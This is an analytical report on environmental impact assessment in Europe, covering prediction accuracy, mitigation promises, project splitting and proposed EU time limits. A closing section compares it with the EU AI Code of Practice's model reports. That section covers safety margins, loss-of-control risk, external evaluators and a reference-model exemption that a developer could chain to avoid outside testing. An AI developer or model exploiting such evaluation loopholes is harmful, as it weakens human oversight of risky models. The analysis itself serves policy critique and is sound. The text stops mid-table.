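An auditor can check a prediction only if the report gives a figure and somebody measures the result afterwards. Including a figure for groundwater takes little extra work, since the groundwater model has already produced it, but neighbours can hold it against the company later. A consultant who wants to keep a client therefore has a reason to write that groundwater will change "slightly", just as an AI developer is safer calling a model's remaining risk "low" than giving it a number.

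### The accuracy of 865 British predictions

In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) looked for evidence on 865 predictions, about 31 per project, from 28 British projects that had received planning permission. They visited the sites, interviewed people and searched the documents.

The auditors could check 488 of the 865 predictions. They judged 383 (79%) accurate or nearly accurate and 105 (21%) inaccurate. They could not check the other 377, mainly because data were missing, the predictions were vague or ambiguous, or the timing was unsuitable, for example when a predicted impact was still years away. They found only six impacts that the reports had not predicted.

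The encouraging 79% covers only the predictions that the auditors could check. Of all 865, they confirmed 44%, found 12% wrong and left 44% unknown. Accuracy across all 865 would be 88% if every unknown prediction were right and 44% if every one were wrong. The true figure is probably well inside that range. I would guess it is below 79%, because a consultant who is unsure of an impact is more likely to describe it vaguely, and the auditors had to leave out vague predictions.

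An accuracy rate also gives easy and hard predictions equal weight. It is easy to predict correctly that a housing estate will not damage a monument a mile away. Predicting how much water a river will lose is much harder and matters more to the decision. The rate also combines errors that overstate harm with errors that understate it. If the quarry is quieter than forecast, the company has paid for an earth bank it did not need, but if it is louder, the noise keeps people in the village awake.

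The six unpredicted impacts suggest that the writers rarely overlooked a whole type of harm. But the lack of data that prevented the auditors from testing predictions would also have hidden some unpredicted impacts. For example, a visitor several years later could not tell that the number of newts had fallen if nobody had counted them in the meantime.

Wood and colleagues called for more of these audits and more enthusiasm for them. Comparable counts from other EU countries are hard to find, so the evidence on how accurate EIA predictions are in Europe comes largely from 28 projects in the UK, which has since left the EU. Those projects also predate the 2014 rules on expertise and monitoring.

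### Promises in Danish reports

Many predictions assume that the developer will carry out the promised mitigation. If the developer never builds a promised earth bank to block noise, the noise forecast will be wrong even though the acoustic calculations were correct. Whether a developer keeps a promise depends partly on how clearly it is written.

Larsen, Kørnøv and Christensen (2018), in *The mitigation hierarchy upside down*, read 67 Danish EIA reports on roads, railways, bridges, pipelines and power lines, dated from 1991 to 2014. They aimed to include every such infrastructure report they could find. They recorded every measure meant to protect nature, more than 1,200 in all. One report had a single measure and another had 98.

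Most of the measures were worded as things that "must" or "will" be done, but only a quarter had a deadline, and only six of the 67 reports made anyone specifically responsible for carrying them out. Some measures were meant to protect "animals" or "wildlife" in general. An auditor could not easily tell whether a developer had kept a promise to help "small animals", and a contractor would not know what to build.

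However, a measure's wording is an imperfect guide to whether it is carried out. Practitioners at a workshop run by the researchers said that measures phrased with "should" were often required by other laws, such as creating a new pond to get permission to destroy a protected one. These measures may be more likely to happen than firmly worded ones that no other law requires.

The practitioners also said that promises get lost after the EIA, when the project passes to designers, engineers and contractors who may know nothing about nature protection. About four-fifths of the measures were for the construction phase, although nearly two-thirds of them were aimed at harm that would come from using the road or railway. That can be sensible, since a badger tunnel works for decades once built. But measures that need continuing work are especially vulnerable, and the practitioners said that land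 was rarely managed for wildlife even when a report had promised it.

The project manager of a motorway near Vejle said his project left out such management because it was expensive and needed an organisation that would do the work every year. In his experience, the department that maintained the road did not want the extra job.

Larsen and colleagues did not count how many of the promised measures developers delivered. They argue for the reasonable hypothesis that vague promises make delivery less certain. English researchers have visited the sites.

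### Promises on English building sites

In her doctoral thesis, *An evaluation of ecological impact assessment in England*, Drayson (2012) reviewed the ecology chapters of 112 reports and then visited seven completed developments that had been through an EIA. Developers had at least partly carried out 84% of the measures she could audit. Of the ten measures she examined for creating or managing grassland and waterside habitats, only three had achieved their goals.

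Seven sites and ten measures are very few, and Drayson needed the cooperation of developers and councils to see them. A developer that had ignored its promises would be less likely to let a researcher in, so 84% may be too high. The gap between the two results still shows that a promised measure can be carried out and fail, as when a developer sows a meadow and thistles grow instead.

Better chapters were associated with better delivery of the promised measures, but Drayson found no significant link between a chapter's quality and how well the measures worked. She studied so few measures that she could easily have missed a link. But there may also be no link if contractors can build what a clear report describes, while its author has never learned whether such measures work.

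In a larger check in the summer of 2024, Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite visited 42 new housing estates in five English council areas (*Lost Nature*, 2024). They walked every street, looking for the features promised in the plans that each developer had to follow as a condition of planning permission. On average, they found 53% of them.

| Feature | Promised | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponds | 36 | 25.5 | 71% |
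| Trees in public areas | 4,654 | 2,820 | 61% |
| Areas of scrub | 141 | 85.5 | 61% |
| Native hedges | 126 | 66 | 52% |
| Wildflower grasslands | 194 | 79 | 41% |
| Bird and bat boxes | 868 | 221 | 25% |
| Shelters for reptiles and amphibians | 60 | 9 | 15% |

The halves are for features that were only partly present. Without trees, the overall figure falls from 53% to 34%, and the researchers gave both figures equal prominence. But bird and bat boxes make up more than half of the remaining features, so the 34% largely reflects boxes. Leaving out both trees and boxes gives 44%. The overall figure also counts features without weighing their value to wildlife, so a missing bat box lowers it as much as a missing meadow.

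Chapman and colleagues chose estates of 10 to 500 houses by size, date and available documents, without requiring that they had been through an EIA. Under the Directive, screening determines whether housing of this kind needs an assessment, and a ten-house estate seldom would. Their 53% therefore measures how well English developers keep their planning promises in general. It is relevant to EIA because British authorities normally secured the mitigation in an EIA report through the same kind of planning conditions, which the same council officers had to enforce.

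Some of the gap between 53% and Drayson's 84% comes from how the researchers counted. Drayson included measures that developers had only partly carried out, while Chapman and colleagues gave a wildflower area no credit if it had been sown as ordinary lawn or mown so often that the flowers had gone. Their 41% for wildflower grassland is fairly close to her three successes in ten. Councils may also pay more attention to larger projects that go through an EIA, but seven sites are too few to show that.

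The housing study has other limits. The campaign group Wild Justice commissioned it, and the researchers acknowledged in an article, *Property developers installing as few as half of promised ecological features*, that it had not yet been peer reviewed. A few counts differ between the text and the main table, but the differences are too small to affect the result. For example, the text gives six reptile shelters and the table gives nine. Two people visited 38 of the 42 sites, and they left out features they could not get close enough to see. The five councils were ones that published all the necessary documents, so less open councils might have done worse. The method is easy to repeat, though, because the plans are public and anyone can check a site for features such as hedges.

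The type of developer made little difference. Council averages ranged only from 44% to 64%, but individual estates ranged from 0% to 95%. The estate that scored 0% was a small one where the developer had put up none of the three bat boxes required to replace a roost in a building it demolished.

Some measures fail for ordinary reasons. Boxes that builders should set into house walls often appear on a separate plan from the one the bricklayers use. On one estate, a contractor was planting a tree in August at 30°C because another firm had ordered the trees and they had arrived weeks earlier. On another site, many trees that looked healthy in April were dead by August. Management plans usually require contractors to replace trees that die in the first five years, but on most sites they had removed the dead trees without replacing them or left them standing.

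Even a fully delivered measure may do no good if it was a bad idea. On a site in the East Midlands, the first survey found intensively farmed fields and no skylarks. Farming then stopped while the project waited for detailed approval, grass grew, and skylarks began nesting there. The developer's ecologists recommended creating new habitat somewhere else, but the developer proposed a small fenced patch between houses, a footpath and a main road. Skylarks nest in open country away from fences and buildings. The council's ecologist and the local wildlife trust both wrote that the patch would probably fail, but an auditor who checked only whether it existed would count the measure as delivered.

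### The monitoring duty

Before the 2014 amendment, the Directive did not require anyone to check results after consent. In *Keeping a promise mitigation in action*, Boyden writes that EIA law in Britain had no specific requirement to monitor mitigation and relied on councils to secure it through planning conditions and legal agreements. Tinker et al. (2005) stress that someone has to monitor and enforce these conditions for the mitigation to work. According to Chapman and colleagues, English enforcement teams mostly respond to public complaints and seldom have the skill to tell one seed mix from another.

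The amendment requires member states to ensure that developers carry out mitigation and to set procedures for monitoring significant harm. Authorities may use monitoring that other laws already require, so a quarry that reports its dust levels under a pollution permit does not have to measure them again.

The duty does not require anyone to compare the measurements with the forecast or to publish them. The Directive mentions analysis after the project is finished only as an example of the monitoring a developer might propose. Parliament's environment committee had wanted a duty to order corrective measures, but the Directive mentions remedial action only in its preamble.

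The word "significant" limits the duty further. In the reports that Singh and colleagues could check on this point, nearly all the significant impacts were no longer rated significant once the writers had allowed for mitigation. If authorities monitor only the impacts that remain significant, they will check few of the measures that lowered the other ratings. Suppose the quarry's consultants say that lining part of the pit will reduce the river's water loss from "significant" to "minor". The lining is then the measure that most needs checking, but the company can argue that there is no significant effect left to monitor. An authority could avoid this by requiring monitoring wherever a "minor" rating depends on mitigation.

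There is little evidence on whether practice has changed since member states had to apply the amendment in May 2017. Larsen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the form and extent of monitoring in Denmark remained to be seen. Denmark now has detailed rules for state roads and railways in a transport ministry order, *Bekendtgørelse om overvågning, samordnet procedure og offentliggørelse* (By-, Land- og Transportministeriet, 2024), which was still in force in July 2026. Such rules show that the duty has reached national law, but not that anyone has taken any measurements.

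One example of promised monitoring comes from a planned motorway across the Limfjord, in northern Denmark. According to papers sent to Transportudvalget, the Danish parliament's transport committee, in 2023–24, the natterjack toads on the island of Egholm and south of the fjord must be surveyed after the road is built, to find out whether the protective measures are sufficient. The promise is useful because it names the species, the places and the purpose, but it would be better if it also included the number of toads that would count as sufficient. If surveyors find 60 toads where there used to be 100, the road authority and a conservation group could disagree about whether the measures were sufficient.

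Researchers could test the amendment convincingly by visiting EIA projects approved before and after May 2017 and comparing how many promised measures were in place and how many predictions had monitoring data. In the housing study, three people visited 42 sites in a summer, so the work would not be especially expensive.

### Repeating the same mistakes

Without follow-up, a consultant who underestimates the water loss at one quarry will probably do the same at the next. The model's forecast was plausible, the authority accepted it, and nobody complained, so the consultant has no sign that it was wrong.

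Consultants do get feedback from the authorities that review their reports. The Swedish consultants Kågström interviewed learned what quality of report authorities would approve, and Danish farm consultants learned which demands the county usually made. Both groups could become better at getting reports accepted without becoming better at predicting harm. Authorities have the same problem, since an officer who has read the reports for ten quarries and approved them may not know how the quarries affected the rivers.

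A small number of checks could expose a consistent error. Suppose ten quarries used the same groundwater model, and at nine of them the river lost more water than predicted. If the model were equally likely to err in either direction, it would underestimate the loss at nine or more of the ten quarries only about once in a hundred times. Consultants could then correct the model, and authorities could add a margin to its forecasts in the meantime. Checking only one quarry would not reveal the error, because its river might have lost more water for reasons specific to that site.

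The same applies to mitigation. If councils knew that seven in ten new meadows fail, they could ask for fewer meadows and more woodland, or require a developer to establish the new meadow before clearing the old one. Without that knowledge, report writers can keep assuming that new meadows succeed, and so call the loss of an old one minor.

Developers have little reason to pay for monitoring. A company gains almost nothing if its forecast proves right, and may face complaints or a demand for more mitigation if it proves wrong. Most of the benefit goes to the villages, authorities and consultants involved in later projects, and those consultants may work for a competitor. Voluntary follow-up will therefore be rare even among honest companies, which is a good argument for making it a legal duty and publishing the results.

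Enforcement can work on a small scale. Maidstone council in Kent employs an officer who visits sites, checks landscaping and ecological features, and can order developers to add what is missing. After two years in the post, he was starting his first prosecutions, against developers who had ignored requests to replace dozens of dead trees. Chapman and colleagues also want councils to publish a clear list of the ecological measures that each permission requires, so residents can check for themselves. Such a list would cost little, because the council has already approved every item on it.

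## Assessment as a formality: late timing, split projects and long reports

Critics of EIA often call it box-ticking, which is too vague to test. They usually mean that developers start the assessment after choosing the site and design, that they split projects into pieces small enough to avoid assessment, or that reports become very long because everyone involved fears a court case. There is good evidence of late starts. Splitting happens, but nobody knows how often. The best data on report length come from Brazil rather than the EU.

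### Choosing first and assessing later

Suppose the quarry company bought its 18 hectares two years before it hired a consultant. The consultant compares the site with two others and finds that quarrying one of them would harm the river less. But the company does not own that site, and it has already paid to survey the limestone on its own land, so it goes ahead as planned. The chapter on alternatives could still get an A on the Lee and Colley checklist. By this stage the assessment can change only details, such as the edge of the pit or the route of the haul road, which may be one reason most of the changes in the Danish study were minor.

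Lee and colleagues blamed late starts for the weak treatment of alternatives in many reports. *Evaluation on EU Legislation* (GHK and Technopolis, 2008), a study of six member states for the European Commission, cites Wende's 2001 research on 42 German road projects. On average, 36% of the time between the start of a project and the decision had passed before screening began, and 83% had passed before the public could take part.

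German planners may have compared routes carefully in those years, with the environment in mind. A late hearing can also matter, as the one on Billund Airport's runway did. But engineers who have worked on one route for eight years will be reluctant to give it up.

Timing matters less for small projects. A farmer who wants a bigger barn usually owns only one farm, so has no choice of site. GHK and Technopolis concluded that EIA could add little to the design of such projects. For roads and power lines, which have alternatives, they saw value in national or regional plans that deal with some of the issues before anyone proposes a particular route. Their list of good practices also includes compulsory scoping and early talks between developers and authorities.

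### One quarry, three applications

If a member state requires an EIA for every quarry above 10 hectares and never examines smaller ones, a company can dig an 18-hectare pit without any assessment by applying for 8 hectares one year, 6 the next and 4 the year after. If the whole pit takes 12% of a river's August flow, the three pieces take roughly 5%, 4% and 3%, and an official could honestly call each of those losses minor.

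EU law makes this harder. In a case against Ireland, the Court of Justice ruled against thresholds based only on a project's size, without regard to its nature and location, so the imaginary rule would be unlawful. Courts also check whether separate applications are parts of one project. Brodies' *Environmental impact assessment*, a law firm's summary of recent cases, explains that an authority should not consider a development in isolation if it is an integral part of an "inevitably more substantial development". But the company could reply that the later pieces were not inevitable, because it had not decided to dig them when it first applied.

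The authority must also consider a project's effects in combination with those of other existing or approved projects, but this is a weaker safeguard than treating them all as one project. Local Government Lawyer's *When two become one* points out that an assessment of combined effects is generally narrower, and that two developments may each avoid an EIA even though they would have needed one if treated as a single project.

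A company may also split a project for reasons unrelated to EIA. It may have money for only the first 8 hectares, or another company may own the access road. Enríquez de Salamanca (2016), in *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, drew on literature, case law and practice, mainly in Spain, and concluded that splitting is more common than people generally accept and takes several forms, only one of which is avoiding the EIA. Pouikli and Tsakalogianni (2022), in *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic*, studied EU case law and Greek practice and note that a company can also split a project after its assessment has begun. For example, the quarry company might remove the haul road from its application halfway through and apply for it separately.

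None of this shows how common such attempts are. Court cases include only the attempts that somebody noticed and could afford to challenge, so they probably miss most small ones.

How easy it is to split a project depends on how a country screens, and countries differ a great deal. Pinho, McCallum and Cruz (2010), in *A critical appraisal of EIA screening practice in EU Member States*, found significant differences in both rules and practice, even though the Directive defines a common approach. The figures that GHK and Technopolis collected show how large the differences were:

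| Country | EIAs a year | Per million people | Screening at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5,000–6,000 | 87 | EIA for any project costing more than €1.9 million |
| Spain | Over 1,000 | 23 | More types of project always needed an EIA than under the Directive |
| Germany | About 1,000 (2001) | 12 | Fewer than 10% of screenings led to an EIA |
| UK | 700 (2005) | 12 | Officials decided, with indicative thresholds as a guide |
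| Netherlands | 139 (2006) | 9 | Fixed thresholds, some lower than the Directive's |

France carried out seven times as many EIAs per person as Germany because it assessed many projects that Germany would have screened out, not because it had seven times as many harmful ones. The same warehouse might have needed an EIA in Lyon but not in Cologne. The type of threshold also affects how a developer would try to avoid it, since the French rule gave companies a reason to divide the budget, while a limit in hectares gives them a reason to divide the land.

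Enríquez de Salamanca wants authorities to examine projects case by case instead of relying on thresholds. That would make splitting harder, because an official looking at the 8-hectare application can ask who owns the next field. But case-by-case review needs confident officials. GHK and Technopolis found that authorities with little expertise tended to demand an EIA whenever they were unsure, since nobody was likely to sue them for asking. Developers then paid to assess harmless projects. Fixed thresholds are easier to get around, but they are predictable and simple to apply, so a small council with one overworked planning officer may do better with them.

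### Screening as a bargain in Denmark

Avoiding an EIA can be good for the environment when the developer does it by changing the project. Nielsen, Christensen and Kørnøv (2005), in *EIA screening in Denmark*, argue that screening is itself a way of regulating projects and can bring environmental benefits at a reasonable cost. A full Danish EIA took 22½ months on average, so if a county official tells a farmer that a new barn needs one only because the slurry tank is beside a stream, the farmer has a strong reason to move the tank.

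The Danish farmers who cut their herds did so only to get under the size limit. The farmer who moves the tank removes the specific harm that worried the official, before spending money on the design. A ten-minute conversation with an official may produce more changes per euro than many full assessments.

But the bargain depends on the official noticing the right problem, because neighbours have no hearing. It also depends on the farmer keeping the promise, and the English housing estates show that developers often fail to keep promises nobody checks. For screenings begun since mid-May 2017, when member states had to start applying the 2014 amendment, an authority that decides against an EIA must list the protective measures the developer offered, so neighbours at least know what to check.

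### Reports that nobody can read

Consultants and officials tend to include everything in a report, because an opponent can use a missing topic in court, while 200 unnecessary pages only cost the developer some money. In Poland, according to GHK and Technopolis, authorities commonly asked for reports to cover practically every aspect of the environment, mainly to protect themselves against appeals. British practitioners complained that opponents went to court over small procedural mistakes, such as a badly displayed notice.

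The same thing happens with large infrastructure in Britain. IEMA's *Infrastructure planning regime* explains that reports include topics that developers should perhaps have left out, because an examiner might treat an omission as a reason for refusal. IEMA, the professional body that runs the EIA Quality Mark, thinks this has made the system less effective and created more work for the people consulted.

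The most useful page counts come from Brazil, where *Does size matter?* found that environmental impact statements averaged 2,993 pages, plus 94 for the non-technical summary. At Lee and colleagues' pace of three hours for 50 pages, one person would need about 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks, to read the average statement. EU law guarantees the public only 30 days to comment, and most residents have jobs. They could read the summary in an evening or two, but it is also the part where a writer can most easily make harm sound minor.

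These were statements for large projects in a country with different law, so the average is a poor guide to a typical quarry in the EU. Length also seemed to depend on the project's size, location and sector, so it isn't always padding. A report on a 400-kilometre pipeline has more rivers to describe than a report on a quarry. But the Brazilian statements contained a lot of baseline information, and British reports also described the site better than they predicted harm. Extra pages therefore seem to go to describing the site, which is the easiest part to write, and a very long report can still be only good enough on the points that matter.

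Agreeing early on which topics to leave out deals with one cause of long reports, the fear of litigation, more directly than a page limit does. A limit would leave that fear in place, so consultants would probably move the same material into appendices. *Does size matter?* also concludes that page limits no longer suit large projects in Brazil. GHK and Technopolis suggested that scoping opinions might be binding, with some flexibility, so that nobody could keep adding topics later. They also pointed to the American practice of publishing a document that explains why a project will have no significant impact, which makes officials justify leaving something out.

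### What assessment costs

GHK and Technopolis found that an EIA cost about 0.1% of the project's cost for large projects and up to 1% for small ones. The EIA for a gas terminal in the Dutch port of Eemshaven cost about €800,000, on a project of €800–900 million. The British land works for an electricity cable cost €6 million, and their EIA cost €81,000, or 1.35%. Some of the work is about the same for a project of any size, so it takes a larger share of a small budget.

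These figures overstate what EIA adds, because they are total costs and authorities would have wanted many of the same studies under other laws. But developers' estimates may leave out the time their own staff spent before applying. None of the six countries monitored costs, so the figures are estimates from businesses and officials, supported by ten sample projects. A 1996 study for the Commission found broadly consistent costs, with an average of 0.5% and a range from 0.01% to 2.5%.

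Dutch projects with an EIA took six to eight weeks longer than similar projects without one, an increase of 20–25% on a procedure of six to eight months. The comparison was possible only for borderline projects, only some of which needed an EIA, so the estimate cannot be applied to motorways or refineries. Part of the extra time went on review by the Dutch commission, a body most countries do not have. Industry representatives considered the estimate reasonable but said a small number of projects had much longer delays. The Danish average of 22½ months measures the whole procedure, not the time that EIA added, so it is not evidence of a longer delay.

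An assessment seems worth a few weeks and 1% of the budget if it moves a pit away from a river, but not if it only describes a pit the company was always going to dig. Industry's main complaint to GHK and Technopolis, however, was that most steps had no timetable, followed in order by low thresholds, excessive consultation, and a lack of skills and staff in the authorities. Governments have since put most of their effort into the timetable.

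### England looks for a replacement

England kept EIA when the UK left the EU, but ministers wanted a simpler system. The Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 allows them to replace EIA with "environmental outcomes reports", in which a developer would measure a project against outcomes that ministers set. The Act left EIA in place until ministers wrote the detailed rules.

Such reports could be shorter if ministers chose few outcomes and courts accepted that nothing else had to be covered. But changing the format would not make developers start the assessment earlier. Somebody would also still have to decide which projects needed a report, so developers would still have a reason to split projects.

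Earlier changes in England do not inspire much confidence. Researchers examined 20 documents behind the 2017 regulations, which applied the EU's 2014 amendment in England. They graded the process on a scale adapted from the Lee and Colley package and found that it lacked new ideas and sound evidence about what would work. They favour testing changes on a small scale and measuring the results before adopting them nationally, which would be a sensible requirement for any replacement.

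### The EU sets time limits

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025) would limit each step that an authority takes:

| Step | EU law now | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 90 days | 60 days, or 45 for changes to an existing project |
| Opinion on what the report should cover | No fixed limit | 30 days from the developer's request |
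| Public consultation | At least 30 days | 30 to 90 days |
| Confirming that the information is complete | No such step | 30 days after the consultations |
| Reasoned conclusion | A "reasonable period" | 90 days after that confirmation |

An authority could extend these limits by up to 30 days in exceptional cases. The proposal would also create a single contact point for developers, combine assessments required under different directives, and let developers reuse data up to five years old if no newer data existed and conditions had not changed substantially.

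The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment, citing urgency. It relied on earlier studies, meetings with interested parties and a call for evidence. Of the 56 substantive replies to that call, 43 came from businesses or their associations. They complained about slow procedures and litigation, but several also said authorities lacked knowledge and resources, and a deadline does not provide either.

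On 30 September 2026, national governments agreed a position that lengthened some of the proposal's limits so that authorities could meet all their legal obligations, according to Eunews' *EU Council makes progress on the environmental omnibus packages* (2026). It also restricted the fastest procedures to a closed list of strategic projects.

Parliament's environment committee approved its version on 4 November by 36 votes to 35, as Miljö & Utveckling's *Snabbare miljöprövning vann med en röst* reported. The full Parliament adopted its position on 25 November, after a conservative group had moved the argument from deadlines to nature protection by adding a demand that the Commission propose a review of the EU's bird and habitat laws. dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament befürwortet Lockerung von Umweltvorgaben* reports that the Social Democrats and many liberals then voted against the whole text, which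 passed with votes from the right.

Parliament's overall limit of 300 days would mainly restrict the gaps between the five steps in the table, because the longest periods that the Commission proposed for those steps already add up to 300 days. Parliament was much stricter on housing, water infrastructure and the modernisation of farms. TASR reports that Parliament wants a full assessment of these projects in 90 days. If the public has at least 30 of those days, the authority has at most 60 for everything else. Some works, such as maintaining riverbeds and existing flood barriers, would no longer even need screening.

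The Irish government, which held the Council's rotating presidency, wanted an agreement with Parliament by the end of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026). After the vote, the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups that opposes the changes, wrote in *Weber’s EPP continues its crusade against nature, with the far right’s help* (2026) that it expects a provisional deal in early 2027.

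### Would time limits help?

The limits would do almost nothing to make assessments start earlier. They apply to the authority, and the Commission deliberately excluded the time a developer spends writing its report. The quarry company could still buy the land and design the pit before hiring the consultants. A guaranteed answer within 30 days might persuade more developers to ask what their report should cover, but they would probably have chosen the site before asking.

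Time limits could reduce splitting a little, because a company that expects a decision within ten months has less to gain from filing three applications than one that fears a wait of two years or more. But the proposed rule on extensions would encourage splitting, because it would require a full assessment only for major works about as risky as the original project or more so. In the example of the three applications, the extensions of 6 and 4 hectares are both smaller than the original 8, so the best tactic would be to apply for the largest piece first. Courts might still treat all three as one project. Negotiators could also close the gap by adding each new extension to the earlier ones before comparing them with the original. The two extensions total 10 hectares, so the third application would then need an assessment.

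Reports might even get longer. Once an authority had confirmed that the information was complete, it could ask for more only with good reason, so a cautious official would ask for everything beforehand. Another clause might have reduced the fear of litigation by allowing member states to bar arguments from court if nobody had raised them while the authority was considering the project. National governments amended this clause to comply with the Aarhus Convention, and Parliament deleted it. I think Parliament was right. Opponents would have raised every conceivable objection during the consultation, and residents without a lawyer would have lost good arguments that they thought of too late.

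A Commission representative acknowledged to Parliament's environment committee in June 2026 that the Commission's proposal covers only environmental assessments, not the whole permit process, according to Agence Europe's *MEPS seek to improve proposal on assessments required for granting permits*. Delays in other permits would therefore continue.

Critics say the real causes of delay are understaffed authorities, poor coordination and too little early planning. The European Environmental Bureau, which makes this argument, is campaigning against the proposal, but GHK and Technopolis also found serious shortages of skilled staff when they were looking for ways to reduce the burden on business. The staffing assessments that Parliament wants would be due within 12 months, and the Commission would report on staffing every five years, but neither step would require governments to hire anyone.

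Without more staff, an authority can meet a shorter deadline only by examining each report less closely. Missing the deadline could be worse, because the project might then be approved without the authority's decision. The Irish Times' *New EU law to speed up construction of data centres* (2026) reports that this tacit approval may apply to projects in priority sectors, including data centres, mining and housing. A developer in one of those sectors would then have a reason to submit a report too long for the authority to read in time.

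## AI model reports: what the EU Code requires and how published reports score

An environmental authority reads the EIA report before construction starts, even when its deadline is tight. The AI Office may not receive a Model Report until the day the AI developer releases the model, and in some cases not until three weeks later. The Model Report has to be detailed, but the public gets at most a summary, so outsiders can grade only what AI developers choose to publish. In one annual index of published material, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

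### Limits the developer sets for itself

The rules for AI model reports are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints the chapter with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The drafters planned for the chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years.

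A company that signs the chapter first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a rulebook for all its models. The rulebook must cover four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and the manipulation of large groups or powerful people. For each risk, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level.

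Suppose an AI developer has built a model that is good at finding security flaws. Under its Framework, a model that can break into 40 of 100 well-defended test networks is in the top tier for cyber-attacks and cannot be released without stronger safeguards. The new model breaks into 30. The company must allow a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's ability, its safeguards may fail, and the model may improve after testing. The company can release the model if the margin is 5 networks, but needs stronger safeguards first if it is 15. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so the company chooses the number.

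The Code's examples of what the margin should allow for include the accuracy of similar past assessments, and EIA law has no such rule. Under the Code, a developer that had underestimated its last three models would have a reason to leave a wider margin for the fourth.

If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess it again. On paper this is stricter than the EIA Directive, which never obliges an authority to refuse a project. But the company itself sets the risk limit, runs the tests and decides whether the model exceeds the limit.

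### What goes into the report

The Code lists 14 numbered points for the Model Report, some with many parts, and also requires companies to report anything that materially changes the risks. The company must first describe how it built and trained the model, how the model differs from its earlier ones, and how it expects people to use it. It must also describe how it intends the model to behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) and the topics on which the model should refuse instructions.

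To explain its decision to proceed, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the safety margins it used, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. EIA researchers had to telephone people years afterwards to get this kind of information. But the Code's requirement is narrower than the researchers' question because it covers only outside input to the decision to go ahead. A developer whose own staff found a problem in testing and retrained the model could meet this requirement without mentioning the episode.

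The company then reports all the test results that matter for understanding the risks and explains how it ran and scored the tests. It compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. Elicitation matters because a model prompted with little effort may fail a task that a determined criminal could get it to perform.

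The Code requires the company to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but it accepts estimates in words, such as a score of "moderate" or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high". An auditor could not check "unlikely", just as one could not check the quarry consultants' "slightly". Two developers could also use the same word for very different risks, and the AI Office would have to work out the difference from the test results.

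An unusually good provision of the Code requires the company to include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and to send a sufficiently large number more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like, but they will miss many scoring mistakes. If one sample in ten was scored wrongly, five random samples would include at least one of the errors about 41% of the time, and 50 would do so over 99% of the time. The provision is therefore most useful if the AI Office regularly asks for more.

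The company also describes its safeguards and their limitations, how it protects the model from theft, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. Smaller companies may give less detail, in keeping with their size.

### External evaluators and the exceptions

The Code requires tests by external evaluators as well as the developer's own, a check that is optional under EIA law. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and must promise to protect commercial secrets. They must also be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. The developer must give them enough access, computing power and time, and the Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most tests.

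The developer still chooses the evaluators but must explain its choice in the Model Report. It must attach their reports as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators decide whether to publish them.

A developer can go without external evaluators in two situations, one of which is when it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then count the missing tests as an extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. But the developer also decides how much weight to give that uncertainty, so a shortage of evaluators need not delay a release.

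The other situation is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code or have been through the full assessment, with a Model Report at the AI Office. The new model may score at most negligibly higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk.

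The exemption makes sense for a small, cheap version of an existing model. But the Code also lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that bring no material increase in risk. Suppose the reference model breaks into 30 test networks, its successor into 32 and the next into 34. Each step might be minor, and a developer that always compared a model with the one before could end up with a model that breaks into well over 30 networks without an outside test. A careful developer would notice the total increase, and the Code requires a wide safety margin in these comparisons, but it does not require developers to compare each new model with the original reference model.

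The exemption also covers most of what the Code requires after release. Developers of models that do not qualify for it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These guarantees are stronger than any that EIA law gives a villager who wants to take measurements in the river beside a quarry.

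The word "independent" needs a definition people can apply, because an evaluator that earns 5% of its income from one AI developer is in a different position from one that earns 60%. In July 2026, the AI Office presented a draft system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence at an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its answers in October and said these views may change.

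Another workshop, planned for January 2027, concerns embedded evaluators, who get long-term, employee-like access to a developer's staff, documents and unreleased models. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asks what these evaluators should be free to publish, including what access the developer refused them. It also raises cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators. Rotation resembles the Gujarat rule that limited how long a firm could audit one factory. So far, the AI Office has only put these questions to experts.

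Much depends on each developer's choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and days later committed to embedded evaluators. The Code would not necessarily forbid withholding access from the institute, because it lets the developer choose a qualified evaluator.

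### When the report is due

The invented developer wants to release its model on Monday 1 March 2027. If it follows the Code's suggested periods, and leaving aside public holidays, its calendar would look like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4–29 January | Public call for external evaluators, open for 20 business days |
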